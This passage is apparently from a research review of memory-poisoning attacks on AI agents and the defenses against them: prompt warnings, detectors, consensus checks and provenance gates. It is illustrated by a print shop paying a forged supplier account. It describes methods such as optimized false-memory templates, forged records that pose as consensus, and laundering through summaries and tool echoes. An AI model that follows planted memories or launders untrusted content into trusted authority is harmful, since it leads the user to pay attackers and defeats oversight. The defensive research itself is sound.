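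*MemSecBench* runs the same fixed cases once for every combination, so it is a static test and cannot show how much an attacker would gain by adapting. It compares memory systems rather than defenses. It also covers a broader set of attackers than the print shop faces, since the malicious content arrives through the user's own messages in 135 cases and through outside sources, such as email and web pages, in only 54.

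## Do filters, warnings and cross-checks on memory withstand adapted attacks?

Filters, warnings and cross-checks all depend on recognizing a malicious memory by its content. Filters and cross-checks do this themselves, while a warning relies on the agent's own model to do it. Researchers have tested all three against adapted attacks, though seldom thoroughly, and the remaining protection ranged from nearly complete to none.

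### Warnings in the prompt

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested four warnings on six models. Their attacker controls a document, such as a web page or a shared file, that the user gives the assistant to read. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves a false memory about the user. In 500 test cases, the attacker wanted the false memory to influence later conversations, for example through an invented brand preference, and in another 200, to influence the assistant's actions.

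An automated search much like the one in *Trojan Hippo Bench* produced a reusable template that could carry any of these false memories. To adapt the attack, the researchers reran the search with access to the format of the defended prompt.

The plain warning told the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content. A program produced the optimized warning by repeatedly revising the plain one against evasive attacks. Marking put tags around outside content and added a strict reminder not to save anything inside the tags. The last defense combined the plain warning with marking. The table shows how often the assistant saved the false memory in the 500 conversation cases, with the rate for the original attack before the arrow and the rate for the adapted attack after it.

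| Model | No defense | Plain warning | Optimized warning | Marking | Plain warning and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 → 93.2% | 0.0 → 2.6% | 69.6 → 84.0% | 16.0 → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 → 90.4% | 1.2 → 15.2% | 4.6 → 4.8% | 1.8 → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 → 6.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0.0 → 0.2% |
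| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 → 98.8% | 6.2 → 64.6% | 4.8 → 3.2% | 3.4 → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 96.2% | 89.4 → 96.6% | 0.4 → 25.2% | 78.8 → 67.4% | 68.2 → 56.4% |

If tested only against the original attack, the optimized warning would have appeared to work on every model. Adapting the attack raised the rate of successful planting from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6. On DeepSeek-v4, the rate rose from 0.4% to either 25.2%, according to the results table, or 21.8%, according to the paper's text.

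The adapted attack did worse than the original in seven of the 24 combinations of model and defense. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the original attack, so the higher of the two planting rates is the better estimate of what that attacker can achieve. By that measure, a developer who chose the best of the four defenses for each model would hold the planting rate below 4% on five models and at about 25% on DeepSeek-v4. But no defense was best on every model. Marking worked well on Kimi-K2.6 and badly on GPT-5.4, and the optimized warning did the reverse.

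The zeros for Claude and Gemini are encouraging, but the search looked for one template that would work across all documents and false memories. An attacker with one target could write for that case alone. Attacks on the undefended models also carried over from simulation to real products. Of 25 attacks that had worked in simulation, 24 planted the memory when Pulipaka and colleagues tried them on the web interface for Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatGPT gave the same result.

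The plain and optimized warnings did not stop the models from saving what users directly asked them to save. The tests of all four defenses covered only assistants that write their own memories. In a system such as Mem0, a separate model writes the memories afterward, so a warning to the assistant may come at the wrong stage.

The same study tested two kinds of detector. The first was a document scanner, a language model that finds and removes planted text before the assistant reads it. It scored above 0.96 for locating that text. The second was activation probes, small classifiers that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. After training on as few as 125 documents, they scored above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The main results include adapted attacks on the warnings but not on the scanner or the probes. Given what happened to the optimized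 warning on Kimi-K2.6, those scores are weak evidence of how either detector would do against an attacker who knew about it. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

### Detectors made for prompt injection

A developer might reuse a prompt-injection detector to protect memory. Dash and colleagues measured how many memory-poisoning attempts four such detectors caught and how many harmless inputs they flagged by mistake. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors on examples of memory poisoning.

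| Detector | Caught, before | False alarms, before | Caught, after | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | – | – |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than malicious ones. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, did best before retraining and slightly worse afterward. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That seems to understate the improvement in CommandSans, which caught more attacks after retraining and raised four fifths fewer false alarms, though it still missed 39% of attacks.

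Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If the print shop received 1,000 emails, two of them malicious, the retrained PIGuard would catch about one of the two and flag about 53 ordinary messages. Retraining raised its detection rate on attacks that read like legitimate content from 18% to 47%, while its rate on attacks with recognizable commands fell from 52% to 48%.

Dash and colleagues used fixed attacks, so these figures don't measure how well a detector works when the attacker adapts. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested their own filter against forged records of an agent's past decisions, such as one saying that a safety check is already complete. The filter adds up several signs of forgery, such as a claim to more past runs than the memory contains. On a health-records agent, it cut the attack's success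 rate from 100% to zero and rejected none of 326 genuine records. But in a small preliminary test with an attacker who knew the filter's patterns and reworded the forgeries, it gave no significant protection.

### Harm that appears after storage

A filter that checks each memory as it arrives can also miss memories that become harmful only later. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases at three levels of difficulty. In a direct attack, a single record is openly harmful. A compositional attack spreads harmful content over several records that each look plausible. In a dormant attack, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

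The table shows how often the agent behaved as the attacker intended, averaged over ten models.

| Defense | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Memory sanitization | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
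| Language-model judge before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Combined defense | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated direct attacks but let more than a quarter of dormant ones succeed. The combined defense, which checks memories before storage, filters out unusual ones and reranks memories at retrieval, did best at every level. All the defenses in the table left accuracy on ordinary tasks at 93% or 94%, about the same as without a defense. A standard filter for improbable text, which is not in the table, reduced that accuracy to 61% and still let 59% of attacks through.

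Preferring reliable sources did almost nothing against direct attacks but worked well against compositional ones. A compositional attack works only if the agent retrieves all its parts together, so a defense can stop it by blocking the retrieval of any one part. When the agent did retrieve all the parts, the attack succeeded about 84% of the time, even with defenses applied when memories were stored.

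Gao and colleagues tested every defense against the same cases. Dormant attacks succeeded against the consistency check 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the whole collection, so an attacker who knew that an agent relied on this check could choose a dormant attack. Rewriting the attack might raise the success rate further.

### Checking memories against each other

A-MemGuard (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a defense against malicious memories that look harmless in isolation. It compares what each retrieved memory would lead the agent to do.

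Suppose the print shop's manager asks the agent to pay the paper supplier, and the search returns four memories. Three point to the supplier's usual account and one to the false account. The model reasons from each memory separately, and software reduces each line of reasoning to a short chain of people, things and relations. A language model then writes a plan that reflects the most common or coherent reasoning and discards any memory whose chain conflicts with it. The system stores the rejected chains as "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its own plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

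The method assumes that most memories are genuine, so retrieving more memories helps. In one experiment, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% of the time when it retrieved eight.

*A-MemGuard*'s 2025 paper and 2026 conference page both report that the defense cuts attack success rates by over 95%. That figure matches the result for one stage of the attack, the health-records agent's retrieval of the poisoned record, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. End to end, the same agent still did what the attacker wanted in 6% to 36% of cases, down from 100%. On a question-answering agent, the end-to-end reductions were between 11% and 36%. Against MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries, the defense lowered the success rate from about 67% to 26% on one model and from 66% to 23% on another.

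The 2025 experiments by Wei and colleagues include no attacker who knows the consensus rule, since all the attacks either predate the defense or were designed without regard to it. Two other teams have since run tests in which false memories outnumber true ones.

Karamchandani and colleagues designed their attack so that the forged records agree with one another and become the consensus. On the health-records agent, the attack succeeded against A-MemGuard in all 50 trials on each of three models, the same as with no defense. A-MemGuard lowered the success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. With 50 trials, differences this small could be chance. This attacker can write to memory repeatedly and label the entries as the agent's own, which someone emailing the print shop could not do. The paper describes A-MemGuard as comparing new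 entries with clusters of old ones, so the version tested may differ from the original.

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume a weaker attacker who controls only outside content, such as web pages and emails. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks against A-MemGuard succeeded 36.0% of the time with three paraphrased copies of the false claim and 68.1% with five. The memory search returned four facts at a time, so five copies could leave no room for a genuine memory. With no defense and a single copy, attacks succeeded 49.8% of the time.

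The cross-check also needs more than one record. *MemForm* (2026) skips it when there is only one, because a single record has no consensus to differ from. The print shop could easily end up in this position. If the memory system replaces the supplier's true account number with the false one, no memory is left to contradict it.

False alarms are also a problem. *MAFIA*, a 2026 study, ran the official A-MemGuard checker on medical records. The checker flagged 72% to 81% of the retrieved malicious records from one attack, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on questions about long conversations that contained no attack. It reduced accuracy from 50% to 38% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 50% to 20% with Claude Haiku 5.5, but by less than one point with GPT-4o-mini.

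*SMSR* (2026) tests a simpler version of the idea, which compares the model's answers with and without memory and uses the answer without memory if they differ. Direct attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time against this defense. However, the scenarios concerned the policies of an invented company, which the model could know only from memory, so the check always flagged the attacker's answer. It would presumably reject many true memories about the company for the same reason. *SMSR* also notes that the defense gets weaker against a persistent attacker who adapts, and that it doesn't guarantee a limit on the attack success rate.

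### Limiting what the agent sees or what it can do

Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, compared defenses that control what an agent sees with one that takes away a tool. The attacker's document looks like a company compliance notice and tells the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The agent saves this rule in one session, goes through two unrelated sessions, and then has to draft a status email. Leong ran 40 attacks for each defense on each of nine open models.

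| Where the defense acts | Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| – | None | 88.6% |
| User's request | Relevance filter | 88.9% |
| User's request | Injection classifier | 88.9% |
| Retrieved documents | Injection classifier | 88.9% |
| Retrieved documents | Small language-model judge | 88.9% |
| System prompt | Four security rules | 77.8% |
| Tools | No tool for reading stored facts | 11.1% |

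The filters on the user's request never received the malicious document, so they could not have stopped the attack however accurate they were. Each filter on retrieved documents received it in all 360 attack sessions and never flagged it. But the classifier was trained on only 60 examples, and the judge was a very small model with 1.5 billion parameters, so their failure doesn't show that a better filter would also fail.

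The security rules helped only one of the eight models that were vulnerable to begin with. The other seven acknowledged the rules but treated the stored instruction as a regulatory duty that overrode them.

Without the tool for reading stored facts, the attack's success rate was zero on eight of the nine models. Two of these eight invented harmless email rules in place of the one they could not read, so their safety was partly luck. On the ninth, QwQ-32B, the rate rose from zero to 100%. This model had refused to follow the rule when it came from memory, but without the tool it found the same rule in the company's documents and followed it. Removing one source of the instruction did not protect QwQ-32B because the agent could still send email to anyone. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, a policy that stopped the agent from sending the email reduced successful attacks to zero.

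Leong reports that removing the tool did not reduce utility, because the agents still completed every task when there was no attack. But drafting a status email hardly requires stored facts. An assistant that needed to look up the supplier's account number in memory could not have done so without the tool.

Leong's experiment used one fixed document, so it doesn't show how any of the defenses would perform against attacks adapted to them. Results from Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that testing with a fixed document can understate a model's vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to store Leong's rule in all 100 runs, but Pulipaka and colleagues' optimized template planted memories about conversation in the same model 64% of the time. It planted memories about actions, which Leong's rule also concerned, 6.5% of the time.

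### False statements and the case for filters

Better training can help a filter recognize disguised commands. It is much less likely to help with a false statement that contains no command, because what makes the statement harmful is often not in the text. Suppose the paper supplier really changes banks and notifies the print shop. An attacker's notice could be identical except for the account number. A filter that judges only the wording can't tell the two apart, so if it blocks 90% of the false notices, it also blocks 90% of the true ones. Comparing the notice with stored memories doesn't solve this, because a real change of bank also contradicts the old account number.

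Dash and colleagues similarly argue that a false network policy looks like a real one until someone compares it with what the agent has permission to store and do. The screening in *Utility Under Attack* missed all 360 false statements, which fits this explanation. The cross-check experiments showed that an attacker can also gain from repetition. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that defenses that look for unusual entries can miss forgeries that seem ordinary or are numerous enough to become the norm.

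Filters are still worth having for the attacks they recognize. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the consistency check cut direct attacks from 45% to 5% with almost no harm to ordinary tasks, and the combined defense did better than any single defense. Ouyang and Hou regard filtering as necessary against openly malicious entries but insufficient against entries the agent derived from untrusted content.

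A filter can catch false claims that a record of origins cannot. Li and colleagues' defense limits what a memory may do according to its source, but it still lets the assistant report a false claim from a web page as what the page said. They therefore see defenses that judge content as a complement to theirs. Ouyang and Hou similarly suggest adding A-MemGuard as an extra check on top of signed memories, but leave open how much utility and precision it would add.

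## How does a provenance gate decide what a memory may do?

A provenance gate decides how a memory may be used based on its source rather than its content. Software around the model labels content as it arrives, copies the labels to anything the model produces from it, and checks the labels on the content that led to each proposed action. The software then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

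### From the supplier's email to the blocked payment

In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe these steps for agents such as OpenClaw, which run continuously on their owner's computer. Each label in their design identifies a channel, a sender and a device. The owner lists trusted senders and devices rather than whole channels, because strangers can use the same channels.

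The supposed supplier's email gets its label when it arrives in March. The software takes the label from the mail gateway's own record of the source, and the model can't edit it. When the assistant summarizes the inbox, the summary inherits labels by a simple rule:

labels(new item) = labels(source 1) ∪ labels(source 2) ∪ … ∪ labels(source n)

The symbol ∪ means union, so the new item gets every label that any of its sources had. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published this rule for ordinary programs in 1976. Under this rule, the note saved in the print shop's memory carries both the manager's label, from her request for a summary, and the outside email's label. Rewording the email doesn't remove its label, because the software also labels the model's own text according to what the model has read.

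In April, the manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the assistant proposes a payment to the false account. The gate collects the labels on her request, the retrieved note and everything else that the model has seen in the session. It then applies its own rule:

allow the action if every label behind it is trusted, or if the user has approved this exact action

The outside email isn't trusted, so the gate blocks the payment unless the manager approves it on a separate device that shows her the details. Her approval is tied to a digital fingerprint of the action, computed from its type, arguments, target and contributing items. Each approval works only once. If the account number changes after she approves, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks the payment.

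A genuine change of bank would go through the same steps. An ordinary emailed invoice would too, even if the manager had typed the supplier's account number herself, because the amount would still come from outside.

The gate covers actions whose effects reach outside the agent, last beyond the session or change something that others will later read. Examples include sending a message, writing a file and scheduling a job. The gate blocks any operation that changes something but is not on its list of known actions.

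### Showing labels and enforcing rules

A system can track all these labels and still leave the decision to the model, by showing it a label beside each memory and telling it to refuse actions that rest on untrusted memories. Maloyan and Namiot call this D1. In their D2, a software gate outside the model decides. An attacker who persuades the model under D1 gets the action carried out, but under D2 the model can only propose the action, and the gate can still block it.

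They tried OpenClaw's existing warning on a case much like the print shop's. An email recommends a "daily health check" and includes a web address the attacker controls. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. In 19 of 20 trials, the model proposed a scheduled job that would contact the attacker's address, even though the note came with markers and a security warning. The test used one unnamed model and one scenario, and the owner had asked for the job, so the 95% rate is weak evidence about warnings in general. Some of the warnings Pulipaka and colleagues tested worked very well on Claude and Gemini.

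In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested which component of their defense mattered. On one set of cases, attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time when the memories contained readable notes about their origin but no gate was running, and none succeeded with the gate.

Asking for approval isn't enough if the request leaves out provenance. OpenClaw's approval step for shell commands depends only on the command, not on where its contents came from. A similar step for scheduled jobs would show the owner a health check they had asked for, but not that a stranger had supplied the address.

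### Seven conditions for the guarantee

Maloyan and Namiot sketch a proof that every action their gate lets through either has only trusted labels behind it or has a valid approval for that exact action. The proof depends on seven conditions:

1. Everything the model can read or write passes through one of ten checkpoints in the software.
2. The software sets each origin label from an authenticated source, and the model can't change it.
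3. The software can list everything that contributed to an action. If it can't, it blocks the action.
4. Approvals arrive only through a separate, hardware-protected channel that the model can't write to.
5. Each approval carries unforgeable proof of who issued it, and the software verifies that proof itself.
6. Each approval works only once, even if two actions try to use it at the same moment.
7. The same action always produces the same fingerprint, and nobody can find two different actions that share one.

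The theorem guarantees that an action was authorized, not that the information behind it is true. If the manager approves the payment to the false account, the money is lost even though the gate met the theorem's guarantee.

It is also unclear how fully a real agent would meet the conditions. The code that Maloyan and Namiot released connects five of the ten checkpoints, those around job scheduling. Thirteen of its 42 tests confirm that particular lines exist in OpenClaw's source code. These tests show where checkpoints could go, but they don't rule out ways to bypass them. The last four conditions are assumptions about the deployment. Maloyan and Namiot also require a sandbox around the agent, because the gate can't stop an add-on that acts without passing a checkpoint.

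Xu and colleagues tested their gate with incomplete and forged records. The gate treats missing information as untrusted, so with 20% of the provenance records missing, it still blocked every attack but allowed only 81% of legitimate actions. With 10% of the confirmations forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded. Few systems seem to protect such records well. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

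Maloyan and Namiot had not tested their design against an adaptive attacker when they published it in May 2026. They published a plan for a study with at least 200 runs per condition, 50 harmless turns between planting and trigger, an adaptive attacker and 50 ordinary tasks. The study does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and they still describe it as future work in the abstract of the journal version. So far, the evidence for the design is the proof sketch and the software tests.

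### What each design trusts

Other designs differ in what they trust and how outside information can become usable. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trusts the least. The table compares PerMIT with four other designs, including TMA-NM, the gate proposed in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*.

| Design | Trusted from the start | What can make outside information usable for a payment |
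|---|---|---|
| D2, Maloyan and Namiot | senders and devices on the owner's list | a single-use approval of the exact action |
| MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou | the user's prompts and entries the user authorizes | the user's approval, or the loss of every strong link to an untrusted source |
| Memory firewall, Xu and colleagues | the system's own records | a recorded confirmation by the user for the same target |
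| TMA-NM, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* | the user and approved tools with trusted inputs | two independent trusted sources, or a single-use approval |
| PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues | what the user types | a reusable approval of one value for one tool, or enough approvals from other users |

One of the main differences between PerMIT and TMA-NM is how they treat tool output. PerMIT initially treats all of it as untrusted, including error messages, and does the same with text that the user pastes. TMA-NM trusts the output of an approved tool only if everything that went into the call was trusted. If the assistant took a company name from an outside email and looked it up in the print shop's own supplier register, TMA-NM would treat the result as untrusted.

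Xu and colleagues use six levels of trust instead of two. From lowest to highest, they are unknown sources, outside content, trusted tools, the user's history, the user's confirmations and the system itself. A claim in memory gets the level of its least trusted source, and riskier actions require higher levels. Outside content is enough for reading information, but moving between web pages requires at least the level of the user's history, and a payment requires a confirmation. The assistant could therefore tell the manager about the supplier's supposed new account but not pay into it. Even an account number she had mentioned herself months earlier would need her confirmation before a payment.

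The agent's own notes are harder to classify, because the model writes them but may be repeating outside content. TMA-NM fixes a memory's authority when the software saves it. A note derived from outside content can't authorize anything, and a note with no untrusted source can inform an answer but can't authorize a payment by itself. PerMIT likewise lets the main model read its own notes but gives them no authority over sensitive tools.

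### How much influence is enough?

The union rule gives a note the label of every source, even one that barely affected it. If the assistant writes a note about paper sizes while an unrelated outside email is in its context, the note becomes untrusted. Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage tries to avoid this by giving each link between a memory and its source a weight from 0 to 1. Only sources above a threshold pass on their labels:

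label(new memory) = least trusted label among sources with weight > threshold

The developer can give every item in the model's context a weight of 1, which works much like the union rule. The developer can also use a second language model to estimate how much each source influenced the new memory. If the developer can inspect the model's internals, the weights can also be based on how strongly the model attended to each source.

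MemLineage treats a memory as trusted when no source is above the threshold, so untrusted content can become usable without anyone approving it. Ouyang and Hou give the example of a judge that scores the first link at 0.9 and each later link 30% lower than the one before. By the fifth rewriting, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. The memory would then lose its untrusted label if the threshold were 0.3 but keep it if the threshold were 0.1. Raising the threshold makes the gate more permissive, and a safe setting depends on how many times the agent is likely to rewrite its notes.

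MemLineage also has stricter settings, including one that blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded source. This stops notes whose sources the software failed to record from triggering such actions, but it would also block an action based on a reminder that the manager had saved directly, unless she confirmed it again.

### Making outside information usable

If outside information could never trigger an action, the print shop could not respond to a real change of bank. All five designs let the user approve an action or a value, but the approvals differ in scope. In TMA-NM, as in D2, an approval works for one action. It names the tool, the value, the amount and the time. In Xu and colleagues' design, a confirmation must match the user, the target, the type of risk and a scope, which could include an expiry date or a spending limit. Their experiments tested only simple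 yes-or-no confirmations.

PerMIT's approvals last longer, and they work differently because the main model never reads untrusted text directly. To find the supplier's account number, it sends a query to a separate reader model that has no tools. The main model gets back a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content, not even whether the search found anything. It puts the handle in the proposed payment. The gate then shows the manager the exact account number, where it came from, and her original instruction.

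If she accepts, the software makes a trusted copy of the number for use with the payment tool and leaves the original untrusted. Later payments to the same account can use the copy without her approving it again. But her approval is not tied to an amount, a purpose or a date. If she approved the account for a $200 invoice, the gate would not show her the account again for a $20,000 one, although she would still have to type or confirm the new amount.

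Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. The second is that if two runs differ only in their untrusted content, and the gate displays the same things and the user makes the same decisions in both, then the main model behaves the same way in both. Untrusted content can therefore influence the main model only by changing what the gate displays or what the user decides.

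These proofs assume that the software follows the model they describe. The guarantee about tool values also assumes that people approve only what they intend. Jiang and colleagues used language models as approvers in some tests, which can break this assumption. They leave adaptive attacks on such approvers to later work.

In TMA-NM, two trusted sources can replace the user's approval only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organizations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank could qualify, but two copies of the email could not. A small print shop may not have two such sources for most suppliers, in which case the gate requests the manager's approval.

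In PerMIT's shared version, approvals from different users add up. In one experiment, an entry needed ten approvals before other agents could use it without a further check. A rejection could freeze the entry and send it to a panel, where 20 of 31 reviewers had to accept it. Counting approvals this way might suit general advice, such as how to fix a phone connection, but ten strangers are unlikely to know the supplier's bank account.

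*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticizes MemLineage for having no way to let an agent act on legitimate outside information. That seems too strong, since Ouyang and Hou's gate can refer the decision to the user. It can also repair an action by replacing an untrusted value with one from a trusted source. If the print shop's assistant had a trusted record of the supplier's old account, the gate could substitute that number and the April payment would reach the real supplier. But if the supplier had really changed banks, the same repair would send the money to the old account.

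### Tracking sessions and tracking values

Maloyan and Namiot's gate uses coarse tracking, which counts everything the model has seen in a session as a possible cause of the next action, without identifying which text mattered. This is simple and hard to evade, but it blocks many harmless actions. If the assistant read one outside email in the morning, a payment in the same session that afternoon would need approval, even if the manager had dictated every detail.

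OpenClaw, a product people already use, tracks provenance coarsely, according to its documentation. After a tool returns content from the network, OpenClaw marks every later assistant message in that turn as untrusted for memory. The process that consolidates memories then leaves out untrusted material. This restriction covers only that process, so a tool with file access can still write to the memory files directly.

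Fine tracking follows individual values. For a payment, the gate would check separately where the account number and the amount came from. Xu and colleagues' gate first looks for an explicit reference to the memory behind each value. If there is none, it compares the values in the proposed action, such as accounts and web addresses, with those recorded for the retrieved memories. When several memories could match, it uses the least trusted one. A confirmed memory about paper sizes therefore can't make the gate trust the false account number.

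Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information, including bank transfers, emails and file access. Coarse tracking blocked all 13. Checking individual values allowed nine, some after a repair, and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The cases were scripted and chosen to highlight the difference, so they don't show how often coarse tracking would block legitimate actions in real use.

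Fine-grained tracking only works if the software can identify where the model got each value. Reading an account number from a proposed payment is easy, but telling which memory it came from is harder. Some experiments with TMA-NM used text matching to do this, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could evade the matching by disguising the value. A model might also assemble a value from several fragments, none of which matches on its own.

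Checking values can also miss the reason for an action. Wang and colleagues distinguish information that influences an action from information that supports it, and note that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If an outside email led the assistant to pay a genuine invoice twice, the account number and the amount could both come from trusted records and pass the check. Coarse tracking would flag the second payment because the email was in the session. PerMIT keeps the email's text away from the main model until someone approves it. A gate that checks only values would need another control over which actions the agent starts.

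## How do attackers adapt to provenance gates?

A provenance gate checks where a memory came from, not how convincing it sounds, so better wording alone gains an attacker little. An attacker who knows about the gate has to make untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source, which researchers call laundering. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Yedidel Louck describes three kinds of laundering and tests them on the paper's proposed gate, TMA-NM, and on imitations of rival defenses. TMA-NM stopped every attack. But Louck built the gate, the attacks and the imitations, so the result means little unless the attacks were strong and the imitations fair.

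### Three kinds of laundering

In self-summarization, the agent restates outside content in its own words. The print shop's assistant reads an email supposedly from the supplier and saves a note about the new account. The note looks like any other the assistant has written, and a memory system that records only who wrote each entry would attribute it to the assistant.

A trusted-tool echo is a reply from an approved tool that repeats untrusted content. For example, if the assistant sent the false account number to the shop's bookkeeping software and the software repeated it in its reply, the number would arrive from an approved source even though nobody had checked it.

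In manufactured corroboration, an attacker plants several items that seem to confirm one another, such as three emails with the same false account number. A defense that counts agreeing memories would accept the number. Forged records got past A-MemGuard's consensus check in much the same way.

TMA-NM's rules are meant to stop all three, because summaries and tool replies inherit untrusted labels and outside items never count as confirmation.

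### Losing the source without an attacker's help

Ordinary memory systems often lose the source of information when they summarize it. Xu and colleagues had six open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write memories from attacks based on AgentDojo. In 96% to 100% of cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's own history, an established routine or something like a confirmation. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention sources, so these rates describe a system that is not set up to preserve sources.

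Many more memories misrepresented their source than led to a harmful action in the test. With one model, 99% of the memories misrepresented their source, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded. A tester who counted only harmful actions would have missed most of the problem, because the other memories were still in the store and another task might retrieve them.

It is also hard to recover a source after the summary has dropped it. Xu and colleagues tried a filter that searched finished summaries for signs of where the content came from, but attacks succeeded exactly as often with the filter as without it.

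In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same loss with newer models. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states something that a later action depends on. In the other, the same statement comes only from a source that can't authorize the action, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion. They combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

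In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some statements with more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorized statements. On average, the models left out 74% of these statements, stored 8% with their limits intact and stored 18% with too much authority. So about two thirds of the stored statements lost the information that should have limited their use.

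When the researchers told the models which statement to store, 56% of the unauthorized statements ended up with too much authority. This fell to 10% when the researchers told the models to record who was speaking, any uncertainty, and whether the user had agreed.

Zhan and colleagues then tested what models do with such memories. Without source information, the models took the unauthorized action in 50.3% of cases and the authorized one in 49.4%, as one would expect if they can't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate, correct authority label reduced them to 5.8%, although GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorized action 33% of the time.

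In an end-to-end test, a model identified the message behind each memory, and software turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, with no loss of legitimate ones. This is good evidence that correct labels help, but the study didn't test how easily an attacker could make them wrong, because its attacker couldn't alter the record of who said what and didn't adapt to the labeling.

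Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that the wording of a memory mattered more than its source. Memory systems turned casual, hedged remarks into confident, dated statements, and agents then acted on these as if someone had verified them. They did so whether the memory named a source, named none or falsely cited an official record. Agents ignored a tag that marked a memory as unverified. When explicitly told not to trust the memory, they referred even correct cases to someone else.

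Kwon's agents decided correctly when a second source was available, and Kwon recommends that memory systems preserve tentative wording. The experiments used constructed settings, so they don't show how often this happens in deployed products. Zhan and colleagues found that naming the source in the text helped modestly but not reliably, while Kwon found no benefit.

### The separation theorem

Louck offers a theorem to explain which gates laundering can defeat. A defense D gives each memory x one of three labels, which run from untrusted through agent-written to trusted. The defense is malleable if some series of laundering steps τ can raise a label without real consent from the user or a trusted source:

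D(τ(x)) > D(x) for some memory x

According to the theorem, a gate is malleable if it bases its decision on a memory's content, or on a record of ancestry that depends on the content. An untrusted memory can then trigger a consequential action, such as a payment. A gate also fails if nothing fixes the memory's label when the memory is written. A gate is safe if it fixes the label according to the memory's true origin and makes exceptions only for two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of the exact action.

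Louck checked these claims with a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. The model is very small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. The program found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states for the safe gate. For the malleable gates, it found a short counterexample in which untrusted content enters memory, the agent paraphrases it and the paraphrase authorizes an action.

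To extend the result to real agents, which may have thousands of memories, Louck found a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. The program confirmed this for the small model. Louck argues, partly by hand, that the condition also holds for any number of memories and sessions, going through each kind of step and finding that none depends on the number of slots. This seems plausible, but no computer has checked it, and Louck leaves a full proof to later work.

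The assumptions matter more than the size of the model. The positive result assumes that the software labels each item correctly on arrival. The model also permits an action only when the security condition is met, so the proof mainly shows that no other step, such as a paraphrase, can undo this protection. That is useful to know about a design, but it applies to a real agent only if the agent matches the model.

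The negative result assumes that a paraphrase can break the link between a memory and its source. A paraphrase can do this in some lineage systems, which trace each memory back to its sources. It can't do so in a system that counts everything in the model's context as a source, because the record stays the same however the agent words its note.

### The eight-model benchmark

Louck also tested eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model went through 24 trials each of a direct attack and the three kinds of laundering. The table gives the average attack success rates.

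| Defense | Rule in the benchmark | Direct attack | Laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | allows every action | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | allows the action if any memory behind it looks harmless, or if two agree | 0% | 68% |
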